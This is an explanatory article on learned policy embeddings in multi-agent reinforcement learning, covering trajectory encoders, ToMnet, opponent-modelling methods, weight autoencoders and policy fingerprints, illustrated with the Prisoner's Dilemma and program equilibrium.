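# Learned policy embeddings as partial transparency between reinforcement learning agents

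## What does it mean for an agent to act on an embedding of another agent?

A policy embedding is a short vector of numbers that summarises how an agent behaves. The idea comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error while affecting one another's rewards. Suppose two such agents meet in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each must cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Before moving, one agent, the reader, receives a vector of 100 numbers that describes how the other, the modelled agent, plays. *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems* (Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, 2018) used vectors of this length for simulated wrestling robots. The reader has less information than the modelled agent's full program would provide, but often more than it could get from a few observed moves.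 *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls this partial transparency.

### Policies, trajectories and encoders

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov game, which *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines as having a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state once all the agents have acted, a reward function for each agent, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. An agent's observation, o, is what it sees of the state. Its policy, written π(a | o), gives the probability of taking action a after observing o. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise the agent's expected total reward.

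*Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a trajectory as the sequence of observations, actions and rewards from the start of an episode to its end. Grover and colleagues include only the observations and actions. An encoder is a learned function that turns a trajectory into a vector of fixed length, called the embedding, z. Some encoders instead take the policy's weights as input, or its outputs on a set of test inputs.

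The reader's policy, π(a | o, z), takes the embedding z as an input along with the observation o, and for any fixed z it is an ordinary policy. The simplest way to build it is to append z to the observation and feed the longer vector to the network. A single network can then treat different partners differently without changing its weights.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and repeated

The payoffs below come from *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), with the one free parameter set to 3. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

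| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who cooperates gives the other player 3 points, and a player who defects keeps 1 point. Defection is the dominant strategy because it earns one point more whatever the other player does: 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both players reason this way, they get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

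The reader therefore earns most by defecting whether z shows that the modelled agent will cooperate with probability 0.9 or 0.1. In a single round against an agent whose choice does not depend on the reader, even a perfectly accurate embedding does not change the best action. The embedding becomes useful only when the modelled agent's behaviour depends in some way on the reader's.

Repetition is the most familiar way to create that dependence. In the version that most researchers now study, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, another round follows each round with some probability p. (If both players know which round is last, they should defect in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the argument unravels back to the start.) Three simple policies serve as reference points. Always cooperate and always defect ignore what the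 other player does. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's previous move. If the game happens to last ten rounds, the row player's totals are:

| | vs. always cooperate | vs. always defect | vs. tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| **Always defect** | 40 | 10 | 13 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 | 30 |

Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates earns an expected 3/(1 − p). A player who always defects earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 4 + p/(1 − p). Cooperating does at least as well as defecting when p is at least 1/3. Alternating between the two moves beats always cooperating only when p is below 1/3, so a self-interested player who expects enough further rounds should cooperate with a tit-for-tat player.

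If a policy depends only on the previous round, a complete embedding is easy to write by hand as five probabilities of cooperating. One is for the first round, and the others are for the possible outcomes of the previous round (both cooperated; I cooperated and you defected; I defected and you cooperated; both defected). Always cooperate is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), always defect is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and tit-for-tat is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0). But complete tables grow quickly. Wang and colleagues needed 24 numbers to tabulate a policy for Kuhn poker, a toy version of poker, and 2,808 for the slightly larger Leduc poker. A learned encoder has to compress, so two policies that differ somewhere may share a vector.

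### From no access to full access

At the bottom of the scale, the reading agent does not observe the other agent before it acts, so it can only choose a strategy that does well against the agents it might plausibly meet.

The history of play is one step up, and tit-for-tat uses one round of it. More elaborate methods, called opponent modelling, fit a function that maps the whole history to an estimate of the other agent's policy. But a history covers only the situations that came up. When tit-for-tat meets always cooperate, both cooperate in every round, so the record reveals only the first two entries of the five-number vector. One of them has to defect to reveal more, and that can lower later payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an opening that begins with a defection and identifies any strategy on a list of familiar ones within three moves. That opening also rules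 out further cooperation with GRIM, which defects forever once the other player has defected. Li won a 2005-era tournament with an entry built on identifying opponents. It opened with six rounds of tit-for-tat instead, which identified them less precisely.

An embedding can fill that gap only if the encoder's input includes other episodes, some of them with a partner who defected on the modelled agent. The embedding z can then distinguish tit-for-tat from always cooperate before the first move. If the input is only the current history, z cannot contain any information specific to the modelled agent that the history lacks. The encoder can still add what it learned in training about which kinds of policy exist and which early signs distinguish them. This can be very useful to an agent that would otherwise have to learn it from scratch.

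The most complete information an agent can receive about another is its full code or weights, but a neural network's weights make a poor input. Lin and colleagues point out that a weight vector is huge, unstructured and not unique, since reordering a network's hidden units changes the vector without changing the network's behaviour. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* adds that at least one of two mutually transparent networks must take in a network with at least as many parameters as its own. In a small test, Wang and colleagues trained a linear predictor to estimate, from the raw weights of Kuhn poker policies, how much a best-responding opponent would win against each policy. Its mean squared error was 0.304, against 0.052 for always guessing the average. A linear predictor is about the weakest one could choose, so the result does not rule out that others could do better, but it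 does show that access to the weights is not enough on its own.

Duclaux and colleagues model all degrees of transparency in one formalism. Each program receives a belief, which is a probability distribution over the programs that the other player might have submitted. Transparency ranges from none, when the belief is the same whatever the other player submits, to full, when the belief puts all its weight on the true program. An embedding provides partial transparency, represented as a belief spread over all the policies that share that embedding. A cruder signal, such as a single number measuring how similar the two agents are, also provides partial transparency.

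Full access has the best-developed theory, centred on program equilibrium. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considered players who submit programs instead of choosing moves, where each program can read the other's text before it acts. One program cooperates if the other is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each earns 3. A player who submits anything else meets defection and earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even when the game is played only once. This arrangement is brittle because, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to one program causes defection even though the comment doesn't change the program's behaviour. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) fixed this with programs that search for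 a mathematical proof about how the other program will act. These programs can cooperate with programs whose text differs from their own, and they never cooperate with one that defects against them.

### Where the vector comes from, who reads, and who reacts

What an experiment's results mean depends partly on whether the embedding comes from past play or describes the policy that the modelled agent is using now. Inference from past play doesn't need the modelled agent's cooperation, and it can work reasonably well. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simple classifier identified an agent's opponent from embeddings formed during play, with accuracy well above chance in all three test environments. But Lin and colleagues warn of policy drift, in which agents that keep learning leave behind trajectories from policies they no longer follow. Applying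 an encoder to the current weights, or to the current policy's answers to test inputs, avoids this problem. However, it requires cooperation from the modelled agent or from someone with access to it, and the agent using the embedding has to trust that it describes the policy it will actually meet.

Reading may also be one-way or mutual. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies the one-way case, in which a single player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn what it will do. This resembles a game in which the simulated player openly commits to a move, except that the simulating player decides whether to give up payoff for that commitment. When both agents read each other, each agent's action depends on a description of the other, whose action depends on a description of the first. Some pairs of rules then have no consistent outcome, as when one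 player's rule is "do the same as the other" and the other's is "do the opposite".

The modelled agent may be fixed or may respond to being read. Grover and colleagues trained their readers against opponents whose training had finished, so the readers could not alter those opponents' policies. A responsive agent might adjust during the game, as tit-for-tat does, or training might change its policy over many games once it begins to lose to readers. An agent's behaviour can also change merely because it expects to be read. Capraro and Halpern (2016) use the term "translucent" for players who believe that the other side may notice a switch from one strategy to another. For example, a player in the single-round game might expect the other to cooperate, but think that with probability q the other would detect a switch to defection and defect as well. Defecting then earns 4 − 3q on average against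 3 for cooperating, so cooperating is better once q exceeds 1/3. With these payoffs, the threshold is the same for the probability of another round in the repeated game.

### Rewarding cooperators and finding victims

An embedding that identifies a fixed partner exactly would let the reader improve on its ten-round totals. Without the embedding, a sensible choice is tit-for-tat, which earns 30 against always cooperate, 30 against another tit-for-tat player and 9 against always defect. With it, the reader can defect from the start against always defect and earn 10 instead of 9. Against always cooperate, it can defect in every round and earn 40 instead of 30, while the partner's total falls from 30 to 0. Among these three policies, nearly all of the reader's gain therefore comes from exploiting the unconditional cooperator. This would change if the partner could adapt or could read the reader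 in turn.

The philosophers David Gauthier and Peter Danielson met the same difficulty when they asked how transparent agents should play. Gauthier's rule, constrained maximisation, is to cooperate with anyone who would cooperate in return. Danielson's rule, reciprocal cooperation, also requires that the other agent would defect if defected against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that programs approximating the two rules do equally well against themselves, each other and always defect. Against an unconditional cooperator, however, Gauthier's program gets 3 points and Danielson's gets 4. This difference depends entirely on the third entry in the five-number vector, the probability that an agent keeps cooperating after its partner defects on it. An agent with a 0 there will answer a defection in kind, so cooperation with it can hold, whereas the agent reading the vector can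 defect without retaliation if the entry is 1.

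## How is an embedding inferred from another agent's behaviour?

Most methods train an encoder on recorded play from many agents, then apply it to a few episodes from an agent that may not have been in the training data. The methods differ mainly in the encoder's training task, which determines what information about a policy the embedding contains. The basic designs date from 2018 to 2021, and newer systems still build on them.

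### Imitating an agent and telling it apart from others

Grover and colleagues treat the modelled agent as a black box. Their encoder sees the agent's observations and actions but never its weights or rewards. It is a small neural network, f, that reads one observation-action pair at a time and outputs a vector. The average of these vectors over an episode of T steps is the embedding:

z = (1/T) Σ f(oₜ, aₜ)

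The average has the same number of dimensions however long the episode lasts. It also depends only on how often each pair occurred, so shuffling the steps of an episode would not change z.

Whether this matters depends on what each observation contains. If an agent in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma observes the outcome of the previous round, the pair frequencies show how often it cooperated after each outcome. That is enough to estimate the five-number vector for the situations that came up, but not enough for an agent with a longer memory. For example, tit-for-two-tats defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row. Against a constant defector, it cooperates after the first defection and defects after the second, so its pair frequencies look like those of an agent that flips a coin whenever a partner exploits it. Grover and colleagues left policies with memory to future work.

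The encoder trains on two tasks at once, one of which is imitation. For each agent, the procedure picks two different episodes and embeds one of them. A second network receives that embedding and the observations from the other episode, and predicts the agent's actions in that other episode. Training adjusts both networks to make the true actions more probable. Memorising the details of an episode doesn't help, because the embedding comes from one episode and the actions to predict come from another. The procedure uses one imitating network for all agents, because separate networks would need far more data per agent.

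The other task is identification. The encoder embeds a reference episode (r), a second episode by the same agent (p) and an episode by a different agent (n). The triplet loss compares the distances between them:

d = (1 + exp(‖r − n‖ − ‖r − p‖))⁻²

The loss is 0.25 when the two distances are equal. It approaches 0 when the other agent's episode is much farther from the reference than the same agent's episode is, and 1 when it is much nearer. Minimising the loss moves the embeddings of an agent's own episodes closer together and those of different agents' episodes farther apart.

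The hybrid objective, which training maximises on average over agents, combines the two:

Σ log π(a | o, z) − λ Σ d

The first sum runs over the steps of the imitated episode and the second over all the other agents. The weight λ was between 0.01 and 0.5. The imitation term trains the encoder to keep whatever carries over between episodes and helps predict actions, but not to separate two agents that act alike. The triplet term trains it to keep anything that identifies the agent, including habits that make no difference to the game, but doesn't require the embedding to help predict what the agent will do next. Given two copies of tit-for-tat under different names, imitation would produce the same embedding for both, whereas the triplet loss would train the encoder to separate them.

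### Wrestlers and speakers

Grover and colleagues first tested the method on RoboSumo, a simulated game in which four-legged robots wrestle. They trained 25 wrestlers, some by self-play and others in pairs, and recorded 10 matches for every possible pairing. One test used new pairings of wrestlers from the encoder's training data. In a harder test, they trained the encoder on 15 wrestlers and tested it on five others.

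The clustering ratio in the table below is the average distance between embeddings of the same agent divided by the average distance between embeddings of different agents. Lower is better, and a ratio near 1 means the embedding barely identifies the agent. The accuracy columns show how often a classifier correctly predicted a win, loss or draw from the two wrestlers' embeddings.

| Training objective | Clustering ratio, known wrestlers | Clustering ratio, new wrestlers | Outcome accuracy, known wrestlers | Outcome accuracy, new wrestlers |
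|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Triplet loss | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Hybrid | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

Imitation alone clustered the agents slightly better than the triplet loss alone, even though the triplet loss targets clustering directly. New wrestlers clustered about as tightly as known ones, but predictions of their results were clearly worse, so recognising a new one is apparently easier than predicting how well it will do.

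The next experiment gave the embedding to a reader. A new wrestler trained against five opponents, with the current opponent's embedding as an extra input at every step, and then faced five opponents that it had not trained against. A baseline wrestler had the same number of parameters but no embedding. Every version came to win almost all its matches against the training opponents. Against the held-out opponents, the wrestlers with embeddings won more often than the baseline, and the hybrid embedding worked best. (Grover and colleagues plot these win rates as curves and give no exact figures.)

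Embeddings computed in advance from matches among the opponents worked better than embeddings computed from the reader's own previous match. Grover and colleagues suggest that opponents may behave differently against the reader than against each other, in ways the encoder failed to capture. They also found that the trained reader's win rate fell when they gave it a different opponent's embedding, and fell most when they gave it all zeros, an input unlike anything in training. The drop with a different opponent's embedding is more informative, because it shows that the reader was using information specific to the opponent.

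Finally, the new wrestlers, none of which the encoder had seen, fought each other. After 1,000 training iterations, the wrestler with hybrid embeddings won 67% of its matches against the baseline, and the baseline won 32% in the reverse comparison. The wrestler with imitation embeddings won 55% of its matches against the baseline, and the one with triplet embeddings won 62%.

The second environment, ParticleWorld, is cooperative. A speaker sees which of three landmarks is the target and sends a seven-bit message to a listener, which has to move there. Both get the same reward, which is higher the closer the listener ends up to the target. To make the agents differ, Grover and colleagues blocked one or two of the bits for each speaker, and each listener learned from only two speakers. Here the reader is a new speaker that receives a five-number embedding of its listener.

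A speaker without embeddings earned an average reward of −11.66 with its training partners and −18.99 with four new listeners. Imitation embeddings raised the reward with new listeners to −17.75, triplet embeddings to −17.68 and hybrid embeddings to −17.20. Hybrid embeddings thus recovered about a quarter of the reward lost with new listeners. The gain may have been limited partly because the encoder barely distinguished the new listeners from one another, with clustering ratios between 0.82 and 0.86. The experiment also simplified the task by keeping only the 14 listeners that had earned the most in pretraining, because no method learned a useful speaker when it trained with all 28.

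Wang and colleagues retested this encoder on poker in 2026. It predicted payoffs against a random opponent slightly better than a newer encoder did, but identified agents less accurately.

### A network that models character and mental state

An agent's next move depends on its lasting traits and also on what has happened to it in the current episode. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, gave each of these its own embedding. Theory of mind is the psychologists' term for the ability to represent what others want, believe and intend. Their network, ToMnet, has three parts:

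- The character net turns each of the agent's past episodes into a vector and sums the vectors into a character embedding.
- The mental-state net reads the current episode so far, along with the character embedding, and produces a mental-state embedding.
- The prediction net takes both embeddings and the current state. It predicts the agent's next move, the objects it will reach and the places it will visit.

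All three train together on many agents. The network's weights come to encode what is typical of those agents, and each embedding encodes what is particular to one of them.

Rabinowitz and colleagues do not explain why they sum over past episodes, but there is a good reason to do so in their setting. The agents carry no memory between episodes, so each episode is separate evidence about the same policy. For any candidate policy, the log-probability of all the episodes is the sum of their individual log-probabilities, and their order doesn't matter. A sum also preserves the amount of evidence, which an average loses. Ten left moves in ten episodes are much stronger evidence of a preference than one left move in one episode.

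Their simplest experiment fits this explanation. Each agent chose among five moves with fixed probabilities, so the counts of its past moves contained all the relevant information. The character embeddings were organised by these counts, even though this version of the character net combined episodes with a recurrent layer instead of a plain sum. The predictions were close to the exact Bayesian answer.

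The other experiments used agents that pursued goals in an 11-by-11 grid with walls and four objects. ToMnet could infer a good deal from a single past episode. It predicted that an agent that had taken a long path to one object would seek the same object again, and that one that had taken the nearest object would probably do so again.

A harder population consisted of agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. Some were blind but had memory, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both. On 120 agents that ToMnet had not trained on, its prediction error for the next move (the average negative log-probability of the true move) was 1.12 with neither embedding, 0.86 with the character embedding alone, 0.98 with the mental-state embedding alone and 0.73 with both. Shuffling the character embeddings among agents raised the error to 1.69. This is worse than the 1.61 that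 guessing uniformly among the five moves would score, because the network had learned to rely on the embedding and was now given the wrong one.

In this population, the character embeddings were hard to interpret until Rabinowitz and colleagues added a penalty on how much information they could carry. Separate dimensions then encoded the type of agent and its favourite object. The embeddings also revealed two groups of agents without memory that the researchers hadn't known about, those that explored by following the wall on their left and those that followed the wall on their right. For blind agents, the embedding contained nothing about the favourite object because their behaviour never expressed it.

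The false-belief experiment adapted the Sally-Anne test from child psychology, in which someone moves an object while its owner is away and the child has to say where the owner will look for it. In the grid version, an agent saw its favourite object and then walked away to reach a subgoal, and sometimes the objects swapped places in the meantime. An agent that could not see the swap headed back to the old location. ToMnet, which saw the whole grid, predicted this even when its training data contained no swaps. But it did not learn a sharp limit to what agents could see, and it overestimated how much distant swaps would affect them.

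ToMnet predicts other agents' behaviour but takes no actions and earns no rewards itself. Rabinowitz and colleagues left placing it inside an acting agent to future work. Each agent it observed was alone in its grid, so none was responding to another agent. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent needs to predict how the other will respond to its own move, and these experiments do not test that.

Training ToMnet also took a lot of data. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports Jara-Ettinger's criticism that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant. An infant learning the same way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. This is a strong objection to ToMnet as an account of how children learn. It matters less for artificial agents that can practise in simulation, because they need the large dataset only during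 training and then need only a few episodes of a new agent's behaviour. It would matter more if the observing agent had few agents to practise on.

### When the reader sees only its own side

The encoders described so far take as input what the modelled agent saw and did. A poker player cannot use such an encoder during play, because the opponent's cards are hidden. *Variational Autoencoders for Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2020) proposes an encoder that uses only the modelling agent's own observations, actions and rewards. During training, a second network, the decoder, reconstructs the opponent's actions from the embedding, so the encoder learns which patterns in the modelling agent's data indicate what the opponent is doing. The opponent's data are needed only during training.

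Their encoder is variational, which means that it outputs a probability distribution over embeddings instead of a single vector. Training maximises

E[log p(τ′ | z)] − β KL(q(z | τ) ‖ p(z))

where τ is the reader's trajectory, τ′ is the opponent's, q is the encoder's distribution and p(z) is a standard bell curve. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, weighted by β, penalises the encoder for moving away from the bell curve, so it should store information in z only where that improves the reconstruction enough to pay for the penalty.

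Papoudakis and Albrecht illustrate the method with 25 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that either always defects or plays tit-for-tat. The agent inferring the embedding should learn to defect against the first and cooperate with the second. This is an easy case because the opponent's first move reveals which strategy it is playing.

They then compared three encoders on four simulated tasks. Each task had five opponents for training and five for testing. A variational encoder with access to the opponent's data led to higher reward than the local encoder against known opponents in every task. But both this encoder and Grover's did poorly with new opponents in two communication tasks. The local encoder led to higher reward than Grover's in over half of the comparisons.

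Grover's encoder was nevertheless the best at identifying opponents. In one of the communication tasks, its embeddings carried 1.20 units of information about the opponent's identity at the end of an episode, out of a possible 1.61, compared with 0.70 for the local encoder. Papoudakis and Albrecht found that this measure did not directly track the rewards. This makes sense if several opponents call for the same response, since the reader then gains nothing by distinguishing them. Identifying the opponent can still help, though. Adding Grover's triplet loss to the variational encoder with full access raised its rewards in both communication tasks, where opponents used different codes and the reader had to know which code it was hearing.

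A year later, *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2021) replaced the distribution with a single vector z, in a method called local-information agent modelling (LIAM). At each step, a recurrent encoder updates z from the reader's observations and past actions. During training, a decoder reconstructs the modelled agent's action and current observation from z. The reader's policy trains at the same time and takes z as an extra input, but the reward signal does not alter the encoder. After training, the reader uses only the encoder and the policy.

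Papoudakis and colleagues compared LIAM with an upper baseline that had access to the modelled agent's trajectory during play, and a lower baseline that was a recurrent policy with no explicit model of the other agent and could represent its behaviour only in a hidden state. In a communication task, a food-gathering task and a predator-prey game, LIAM's rewards were closer to the upper baseline than to the lower one. A variational version did worse in the communication task, probably because the variational penalty removed too much information. The worst variant reconstructed the controlled agent's own trajectory instead of the other agent's, which suggests that much of LIAM's benefit comes from training it to reconstruct the other agent's trajectory.

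The communication task also shows how a reader can get information by acting. Two agents must each reach the landmark of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour. In one episode, the reader sent different messages and watched how its partner moved in response. By step 7 the reader's embedding wrongly indicated that the reader was blue, and it set off towards the blue landmark. After a few more exchanges the embedding correctly changed to red, and the reader turned around. Across episodes, the decoder recovered both the partner's action and the reader's colour with more than 90% accuracy after 10 steps. Accuracy was lower in the other two environments, where the reader often could not see the agents it was modelling.

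LIAM works only if the modelled agent's actions affect what the agent using LIAM observes. Otherwise, as Papoudakis and colleagues point out, the encoder can learn only an average over the possible agents. They also evaluated LIAM against the same ten policies it had trained with, so these results do not show how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

*Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (2021) introduced MeLIBA, which uses a two-level variational encoder to form beliefs about other agents and trains it jointly with a policy that acts on those beliefs. A recurrent policy that received only the interaction history did worse than one trained explicitly to model the other agents' actions. More recently, *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) applied LIAM's encoder-decoder design to cyber defence, where the defender sees its own network but not the attacker's view of it.

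### Placing similar policies close together

The triplet loss treats any two agents with different labels as different, however alike they are. Jiang, Yu and Lu (2021), in *Metric Policy Representations for Opponent Modeling*, argue that this hurts generalisation, because a reader that meets a new opponent should be able to treat it like the most similar ones it knows. Their encoder trains on pairs of opponents and minimises

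(‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ − D(πᵢ, πⱼ))²

so that the distance between two embeddings matches D, the distance between the two policies. To estimate D, they hold the reader's policy fixed, let it play each opponent and count how often each combination of the reader's action and the opponent's action occurs. D is then a standard measure of the difference between the two sets of frequencies.

The results depend on how the reader plays. If the reader always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat produce the same joint actions, so D is zero. A reader that moves at random would separate these two, but could hardly tell tit-for-tat from an agent that ignores the reader and flips a coin. Tit-for-tat copies the reader's previous move, which is unrelated to the reader's current move, so all four combinations of moves occur equally often, as they do with the coin-flipper. Jiang and colleagues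 acknowledge that their measure loses information about timing and that this could be critical in some settings.

The experiments covered three games. In Push, the reader tries to touch a target while a defender blocks it. A single number sets how close the reader can get to the target before the defender responds. The reader trained against defenders with values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.75 and 1.0, then faced one with a value of 0.5. In Keep, the reader holds a ball near a point while an opponent pulls it away, and the test opponents pulled in random directions with random force. In a football game, the reader was a goalkeeper that trained against three shooters and then faced seven new ones. In all three games, the reader earned more reward with metric embeddings than with triplet embeddings, action-predicting embeddings or no embedding.

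The comparison favours the metric approach in two ways. First, for the football game, Jiang and colleagues put the same shooter into the training set twice under different labels, which the triplet loss handles badly. Second, they tested action prediction and the triplet loss only separately, leaving out the combination of imitation and triplet loss that had generally worked best for Grover and colleagues.

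### Learning which information matters

Each of these methods fixes in advance what the embedding should predict. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* argues that the right choice depends on the task. A rock-paper-scissors player only needs to predict the opponent's next action, while a chess player also needs to anticipate positions many moves ahead.

MIX trains four encoders whose only inputs are the reader's own observations and actions. The encoders learn to predict, respectively, the opponent's next action, the opponent's current observation, a future state of the game and the reader's future reward. A gating network then computes a weighted sum of the four embeddings. It trains together with the reader's policy, so it learns to give more weight to whichever information raises the reader's reward.

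The reward encoder is the new element. For each embedding, it has to pick out the total reward that followed it from among all the totals in a batch of training data. The justification is an inequality:

H(G | o, z) ≤ H(r) − I(z; r) + C

The left side is the reader's uncertainty about its total future reward, G, given its observation and the embedding. On the right, H(r) is the uncertainty about the rewards over the next several steps, I(z; r) is the information the embedding carries about those rewards, and C does not depend on the embedding. A more informative embedding therefore lowers the upper bound on the reader's uncertainty, although the uncertainty itself may not fall by the same amount.

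An embedding could predict reward without describing the opponent at all, for instance by recording that the reader is about to score. The opponent-identification test partly checked for this. A classifier identified opponents better from the reward embeddings than from those of an untrained encoder of the same design. The comparison is important because even an untrained recurrent network preserves traces of the history that a classifier can use.

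MIX matched or beat its competitors in most settings. In Kuhn poker, it and LIAM did best. In predator-prey, MIX beat every other method. An encoder that predicted only future states did worse in one version of that game than having no opponent model. That encoder matched MIX in some versions of the food-gathering task and slightly beat it in one version with new opponents. MIX also led in a football scenario with six opponents.

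Running each of MIX's four encoders alone gives more direct evidence for the argument. Each did poorly in at least one environment. MIX did at least as well as all of them in three of the four environments, and only one of them beat it in Kuhn poker. MIX also weighted the encoders differently in different games. The reward encoder contributed most in two environments, while in Kuhn poker the encoders for the future state and the opponent's observation, which includes its hidden card, mattered more. The choice of prediction target therefore seems to matter a good deal, at least for readers that face fixed opponents drawn at random, the only case MIX was designed for.

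### What the objectives discard

These objectives all score the encoder on situations that occurred in the data, so none of them can distinguish always cooperate from tit-for-tat if nobody has defected against either. Predicting reward does not solve this problem. A reader that always cooperates earns 3 points a round with both policies, so an encoder trained to predict the reader's future reward can discard the difference between them. But if the reader started to defect, its reward would depend on which policy it faced.

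Rare events also carry little weight in the imitation objective. If a partner defects in one round out of a thousand, the agent's response makes up about a thousandth of the objective, and a short vector may leave it out to encode more common behaviour. Agents that reliably cooperate with one another seldom show how they respond to defection, so their records are poor evidence of whether an agent would reciprocate defection or keep cooperating and be exploited.

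## What changes when a shared encoder supplies the embedding?

The designers of two agents can agree on one encoder and run it on the policies themselves instead of on records of play. This can show how an agent would respond to defection, which records of play between cooperators don't show. Nobody has to defect on the modelled agent, because its network can receive the observation "I cooperated and you defected" as a test input. If the policy depends only on the previous round, five such inputs give the complete five-number vector. However, the modelled agent's side has to grant some access to the network, and the reader has to trust that the vector is genuine.

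### Compressing weights and compressing behaviour

The most direct construction is a weight autoencoder. One network, f, compresses the policy's weights, W, into an embedding, and a second network, g, tries to rebuild the weights from it. Training minimises

‖W − g(f(W))‖²

This objective counts errors in all weights equally, whether or not they change what the policy does. Reordering the hidden units is the best-known change that has no effect on behaviour. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists others, such as adding the same constant to all the scores that a softmax function turns into probabilities. The poker policies that Wang and colleagues studied had three hidden layers of 256 units each. The units of a single layer have 256! possible orders, a 507-digit number, and every order gives the same play. Some newer encoders avoid the problem with layers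 whose result does not depend on the order of the units. Others treat the policy network as a graph, with units as nodes and weights as edges.

A functional encoder changes the objective instead. It still compresses and rebuilds the weights, but training compares the original policy with the rebuilt one by their action probabilities on sampled inputs, I:

E[KL(π_W(· | I) ‖ π_Ŵ(· | I))]

Ŵ stands for the rebuilt weights, and KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A rebuilt network with its units in a different order now counts as a perfect reconstruction. But the encoder still takes the raw weights as input, so it has to learn from examples that networks with differently ordered units can be the same policy.

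The embedding also depends on the choice of inputs. *From Parameters to Behaviors* (2025) describes an autoencoder of this kind for single-agent tasks, with 1,000 sampled states in each training step. *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression* (2026) compares policies by the states they visit, and compresses networks of 1,218 to 1,638 weights into one to eight numbers. When two cooperators play each other, an objective based on visited states would again leave out the response to defection, which sampling from all possible inputs would include.

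### Policy fingerprints

A fingerprint does without the weights altogether. Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Evaluation Networks*, introduced it as a way to predict how much reward a policy will earn. They feed the policy a fixed set of test states, s₁ to sₙ, and join its outputs into one vector:

z = [π(· | s₁), …, π(· | sₙ)]

A second network, the evaluator, predicts the policy's total reward from this vector. The test states start as random noise, and training adjusts them together with the evaluator's weights to improve the prediction. The test states therefore move towards situations where a policy's action helps predict its total reward.

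Harb and colleagues tried this on Cart Pole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They generated 1,000 random policies and discarded any that scored above 30 out of 100. They trained the evaluator on the rest, then adjusted the weights of new policies to raise the predicted reward. For policies with a hidden layer, 20 test states and two actions gave a fingerprint of 40 numbers, and the new policies reached nearly the best possible score. An evaluator given the flattened weights instead did not work for these policies. For policies without a hidden layer, the two inputs worked about equally well, as one would expect, since there are no hidden units to reorder.

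Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, used 200 test states for policies with about 70,000 weights, but found that far fewer can be enough. In Swimmer, a simulated swimming task, they recorded a near-optimal policy's actions in three learned test states and trained a new network to match only those actions. The new network scored 355, compared with 364 for the original policy. Walker, a harder task, needed at least 50 test states for a score above 2,000.

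The Swimmer result probably does not carry over to strategic games. A swimming policy's actions can vary smoothly between neighbouring states, so its actions in a few states determine the rest. But an agent's response to defection need not resemble its response to cooperation. Always cooperate and tit-for-tat choose the same action in three of the five situations in the five-number vector and opposite actions in the two that follow a defection by the partner. A fingerprint with no test state for either of those two situations cannot distinguish the strategies. Learning the test states does not prevent this if the evaluator trains only on games between cooperators, where the difference does not affect the reward.

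*Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (2022) describes the same property in training. Training that adjusts a policy through its fingerprint ignores any weight change that leaves the policy's outputs on the test states unchanged. This helps when the change only reorders units, but a reader of the fingerprint would want to know about a change that alters behaviour on other states.

Policies with memory need sequences of test inputs, since their output depends on what came before. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber, 2024) compared fixed sequences with adaptive ones, in which each input depends on the network's earlier outputs. The encoded networks were sequence models, not game players. Each encoder produced 16 numbers, which a second network had to use to imitate the original. On networks trained to generate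 strings from simple artificial languages, the imitation error was 0.015 with adaptive tests, 0.023 with fixed ones and between 0.043 and 0.051 with four encoders that took the weights as input. Two of those four ignore the order of hidden units, yet they did no better than an encoder of flattened weights trained on randomly reordered copies, so the order of hidden units is not the only difficulty in encoding weights. On networks that classified handwritten digits, adaptive and fixed tests both gave an error of 0.017, against 0.024 for the best weight encoders.

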